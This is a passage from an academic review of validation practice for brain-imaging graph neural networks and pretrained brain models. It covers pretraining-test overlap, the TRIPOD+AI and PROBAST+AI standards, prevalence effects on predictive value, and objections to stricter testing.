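*NeurDuo-EEG* (2026), which concerns scalp recordings, distinguishes corpus overlap from domain overlap. Corpus overlap means that the pretraining data included the test dataset itself. Domain overlap means that the pretraining data included a different dataset of the same kind, which is a normal benefit of pretraining. The paper's audit found that LaBraM, a widely used EEG model, had corpus overlap on one of the tests. No version of LaBraM without the overlap exists, so the researchers kept its result and marked it.

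Brain graph models are also sometimes tested on datasets that were used to pretrain them. Wei and colleagues list ABIDE I, ADHD-200 and the Healthy Brain Network (HBN) among the pretraining data for their graph model, and five of the ten diagnostic tasks in their main comparison use ADHD-200 or HBN. They label these datasets "internal" tests, but the main results table doesn't separate them from the others.

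The overlap doesn't seem to have made much difference. The pretrained model's AUC was higher than a plain GCN's by an average of 7.6 points on those five tasks and 7.4 points on the other five. This is weak evidence, because the tasks differ and the two models have different architectures. One of the other five tasks also uses an earlier phase of an Alzheimer's study whose later phase was in the pretraining data, so some people may appear in both.

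The effect may be small, because the model was pretrained to fill in hidden parts of a graph and to recognise two altered versions of the same graph, and neither task needs a diagnosis. Pretraining then resembles using a population graph that includes the test people's scans but not their labels. However, the model also receives a text token for the task or disorder during pretraining, which would leak the diagnosis if patients and controls in the same dataset got different tokens.

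Newer work is more careful about overlap between pretraining and test data. *CoFlu-Brain* (2026) describes a model pretrained on 13,444 people, with both ABIDE collections left out. Its developers label their tests on two other datasets "in-cohort" because the pretraining data included unlabelled scans from them. *Open-fMIND* (2026) reports that a model called Brain-Semantoks recognised autism in ABIDE with 63.1% accuracy after pretraining on UK Biobank, and 62.0% after pretraining on 9,662 people from openly available datasets. UK Biobank recruited middle-aged and older British adults, so it almost certainly includes none of ABIDE's participants. A simple classifier predicted the diagnosis from the frozen model's output, so training the model further might have raised both figures.

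Both versions beat a copy with random weights on autism, but neither clearly did on ADHD. Rahbar recommends comparing every pretrained brain model with such an untrained copy and with a simple classifier on the raw input. He notes that the papers on BrainLM and Brain-JEPA, two well-known fMRI models, omit the untrained copy. To measure directly how overlap between pretraining and test data affects results, a team would have to pretrain the same model twice, with and without the test cohort.

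### Reporting and appraisal standards

Two standards cover much of this protocol for medical prediction models in general. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, set out what a paper should report, in 27 items with 52 parts. For a GNN study, the most relevant parts require authors to:

- explain how they divided the data and justify the sample size for training and for testing
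- describe every step of building the model, including the tuning
- give accuracy with confidence intervals, and report any differences between hospitals that they examined
- say where readers can find the protocol, registration, data and code.

A poor paper can still comply with the checklist, and Collins and colleagues stress that the checklist doesn't measure quality. For example, authors who had no protocol satisfy the protocol item by saying so, and no item explicitly requires authors to report results for every configuration they tried.

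*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) updates the older PROBAST checklist and splits it into 16 questions about how a team developed a model and 18 about how the team tested it. An assessor must judge whether the team avoided leakage, repeated all the development steps inside cross-validation, and tested the model on data that had not been artificially balanced. Other questions cover whether the inputs would be available when a clinic used the model, and whether the person who made the diagnosis knew the inputs. Asking these last two questions would have exposed the questionnaire problem in the autism audit.

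Neither standard covers whether models are compared fairly. A study could get a low risk-of-bias rating for its GNN's accuracy and still report a five-point gain over an untuned support vector machine.

The available evidence on compliance is discouraging, though none of it is specific to GNNs. *Methodological and Quality Flaws in the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a review of mental health research, rated the analysis at high risk of bias in 139 of 153 studies and at low risk in five. *Magnetic Resonance Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence in Predicting Prostate Cancer Biochemical Recurrence*, an early application of PROBAST+AI, rated testing at high risk of bias in 13 of 28 studies, at unclear risk in 13 and at low risk in two.

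Risk-of-bias ratings partly measure how much authors reported. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* used the older checklist on the grounds that, for older papers, results from the new one would be "dominated by underreporting rather than demonstrated bias". A single missing feature can also decide the rating. *Machine Learning for Parkinson’s Disease Biomarkers* rated any study without an external test set as high-risk, so it also calculated the ratings without that question. A scoring system for TRIPOD+AI, described in *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025), should make future counts of missing information easier to compare.

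### From a sound accuracy to a useful test

Suppose a network passes every check and has a sensitivity and specificity of 75% at new hospitals. Its usefulness still depends on how common the disorder is among the people tested. If 3% of them have it, 1,000 people include 30 patients and 970 others. The network correctly flags 22.5 of the patients on average and wrongly flags 242.5 of the others, so the share of positive results that are correct is

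$$\frac{22.5}{22.5+242.5}\approx 8.5\%.$$

Only 8 or 9 of every 100 positive results are correct.

| Share of people with the disorder | Positive results that are correct | Negative results that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in many studies | 75% | 75% |
| 20% | 43% | 92% |
| 3% | 8.5% | 99% |

Telling all 1,000 people that they don't have the disorder would be right 97% of the time, so the 99% is less impressive than it looks. For half of the positive results to be correct at 3% prevalence, the network would need a specificity of about 97.7%. When the best blend in the autism competition was set to wrongly flag only 3% of controls, it found only a quarter of the autistic people. At 3% prevalence, about one in five of its positive results would be correct.

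A network's scores need adjusting when the illness is more or less common in the population than in the training data. If a team trains on equal numbers of patients and controls, a well-calibrated score of 75% means a 75% chance of illness in a group with the same balance. In a population with 3% prevalence, the same score means a chance of about 8.5%.

The disorder is far more common among people at a psychiatric clinic than in the general population, which improves these figures. But people at the clinic who don't have the disorder usually have some other problem, which makes them harder to distinguish from those who do than healthy volunteers are. The Japanese depression classifier labelled 83% of people with schizophrenia as depressed. Suppose it also recognised 75% of people with depression, and a clinic saw equal numbers of both groups. A positive result would then be correct 47% of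 the time, compared with 50% if the clinic called everybody depressed.

Researchers could more often use existing data to test whether models can tell one disorder from another. The Healthy Brain Network (HBN) dataset covers several disorders, but Wei and colleagues split it into separate tasks that each compare one disorder with controls. Distinguishing children with depression from children with anxiety in that dataset would be closer to a decision that clinicians face.

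### Objections to stricter testing

The full protocol takes more computing. If one training run lasts ten seconds, the 405 runs in the example take a little over an hour, but repeating them for 99 shuffles takes more than four days. A team can use 20 shuffles instead, which take less than a day and are enough to reveal a serious leak. Repeating the pretraining of a large model for every fold would take too much computing, but its developers can exclude the test cohorts from the pretraining data once, at the start.

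Holding people out for testing also leaves less training data, and GNNs may need more data than simpler models. Cross-validation limits the loss because each person is used for training in most folds, and the team can train the final network on everyone after testing. A permanently locked test set leaves less data for training. In the autism audit, holding out three sites with 359 of the 871 people lowered the AUC by only one or two points compared with leaving out one site at a time. A model that improves steadily with thousands of people could lose more. A small dataset such as COBRE is too small for a locked test set and is better used to explore ideas that a larger study can test.

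Defenders of GNNs can also argue that testing on unseen sites is too strict, since a hospital could adjust a network to some local scans before using it. As with site correction, studies should report both results, one with no local data and one after adjusting the network on a stated number of local people, who are excluded from the score. If a network is meant for a single hospital, its developers don't need other sites, but they should train it on that hospital's earlier patients and test it on later ones.
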